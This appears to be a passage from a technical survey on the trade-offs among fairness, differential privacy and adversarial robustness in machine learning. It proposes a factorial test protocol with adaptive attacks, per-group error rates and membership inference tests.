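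More recent work often uses different definitions of privacy or robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) reports a model trained across 30 simulated or real hospital partitions of one medical dataset to predict deaths in intensive care. Its demographic parity gap fell from 24.8 to 3.1 points, and it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 85.7% of the time. Attacks that tried to infer a sensitive attribute succeeded only 48% to 53% of the time. These are good results for privacy and fairness, but the attacks don't test whether someone could change a prediction by altering a patient's data.

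*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) trains one network to transform people's data and another to infer a sensitive attribute from the result. The first network learns to make the second fail while keeping predictions accurate and the parity gap small. Privacy here means hiding the attribute, not differential privacy. Even if the second network fails, a stronger one might succeed. The method also doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about who was in the training data.

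*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) describes a dilemma for developers who train fair models on private data. Robust training methods may make the model unfair, even alongside a fairness method, while other training methods leave it open to attacks that make it unfair. This supports testing fairness, privacy and robustness together, because a fairness method and a robustness method that each pass their own test may fail when combined.

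### A test protocol

A convincing test would train eight models, covering every combination of adversarial training, a fairness method and DP-SGD, each present or absent. All eight would use the same architecture and data splits, and each would be trained with several random seeds. This design separates the effect of adding a third method from the effects of the pairs. Suppose robust accuracy is 37% with adversarial training alone, 34% when the developer adds fairness and 30% when the developer adds privacy instead. If the two losses added up, all three methods together would give 27%. A result of 20% would suggest a further conflict that doesn't appear when only two methods are combined.

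Each model should get the same amount of tuning. If each method has three possible settings, a model using one method has three versions and a model using all three methods has 27, so an exhaustive search gives the combined model more chances to do well by luck. Giving every model the same number of training runs avoids this, although the runs should cover a sensible range of settings for each method. For private models, the developer should choose settings using public data or count the choice towards the privacy budget. The same applies to any other step that uses private records, such as setting thresholds or updating a fairness penalty.

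The attacks should be *adaptive*, meaning that the tester designs them with full knowledge of the defence. If a bank uses a different threshold for each group, an attack should push each applicant across their own group's threshold, not across 50%. Duddu and colleagues tuned their attacks separately for each defence and reported the most damaging version. On face images they could use only attacks based on the ordinary classification loss, because another standard loss in AutoAttack doesn't work with two classes. A test of a two-class model should therefore add several random starting points and an attack that needs no gradients.

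If a model is meant to satisfy parity, the tester should run a parity attack in both directions as well as the accuracy attacks, at the same radius and using the fairness criterion that the bank has adopted. If the bank is worried about poisoned data, the test should let the attacker concentrate the poison in the smallest cell. *GuardFed* (2025) describes an attack on federated learning that can damage accuracy, fairness or both, which is another reason to test joint attacks.

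The results should include each group's rate of positive predictions, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, with and without an attack, because a gap alone can't show whether one group gained or the other lost. The number of people behind each rate also matters because it affects the rate's precision. For group 1, a true-positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 reliable borrowers, but 5.7 points with 50, which is larger than many of the differences between training methods.

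The tester should report the full privacy budget and run membership inference attacks on each group separately. Cresswell notes that fairness training can protect against standard membership attacks while making a model more vulnerable to attacks that take group membership into account. The attacks should also use perturbed inputs, since these revealed more about some adversarially trained models. Even if every attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, so the test can't replace the formal guarantee.

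Finally, the developer should decide before training how far each result may fall short of its single-method baseline. A bank might accept robust accuracy that is 3 points lower and an equal-opportunity gap that is 2 points larger, at the same privacy budget. The test needs enough people and training runs to detect differences of that size.
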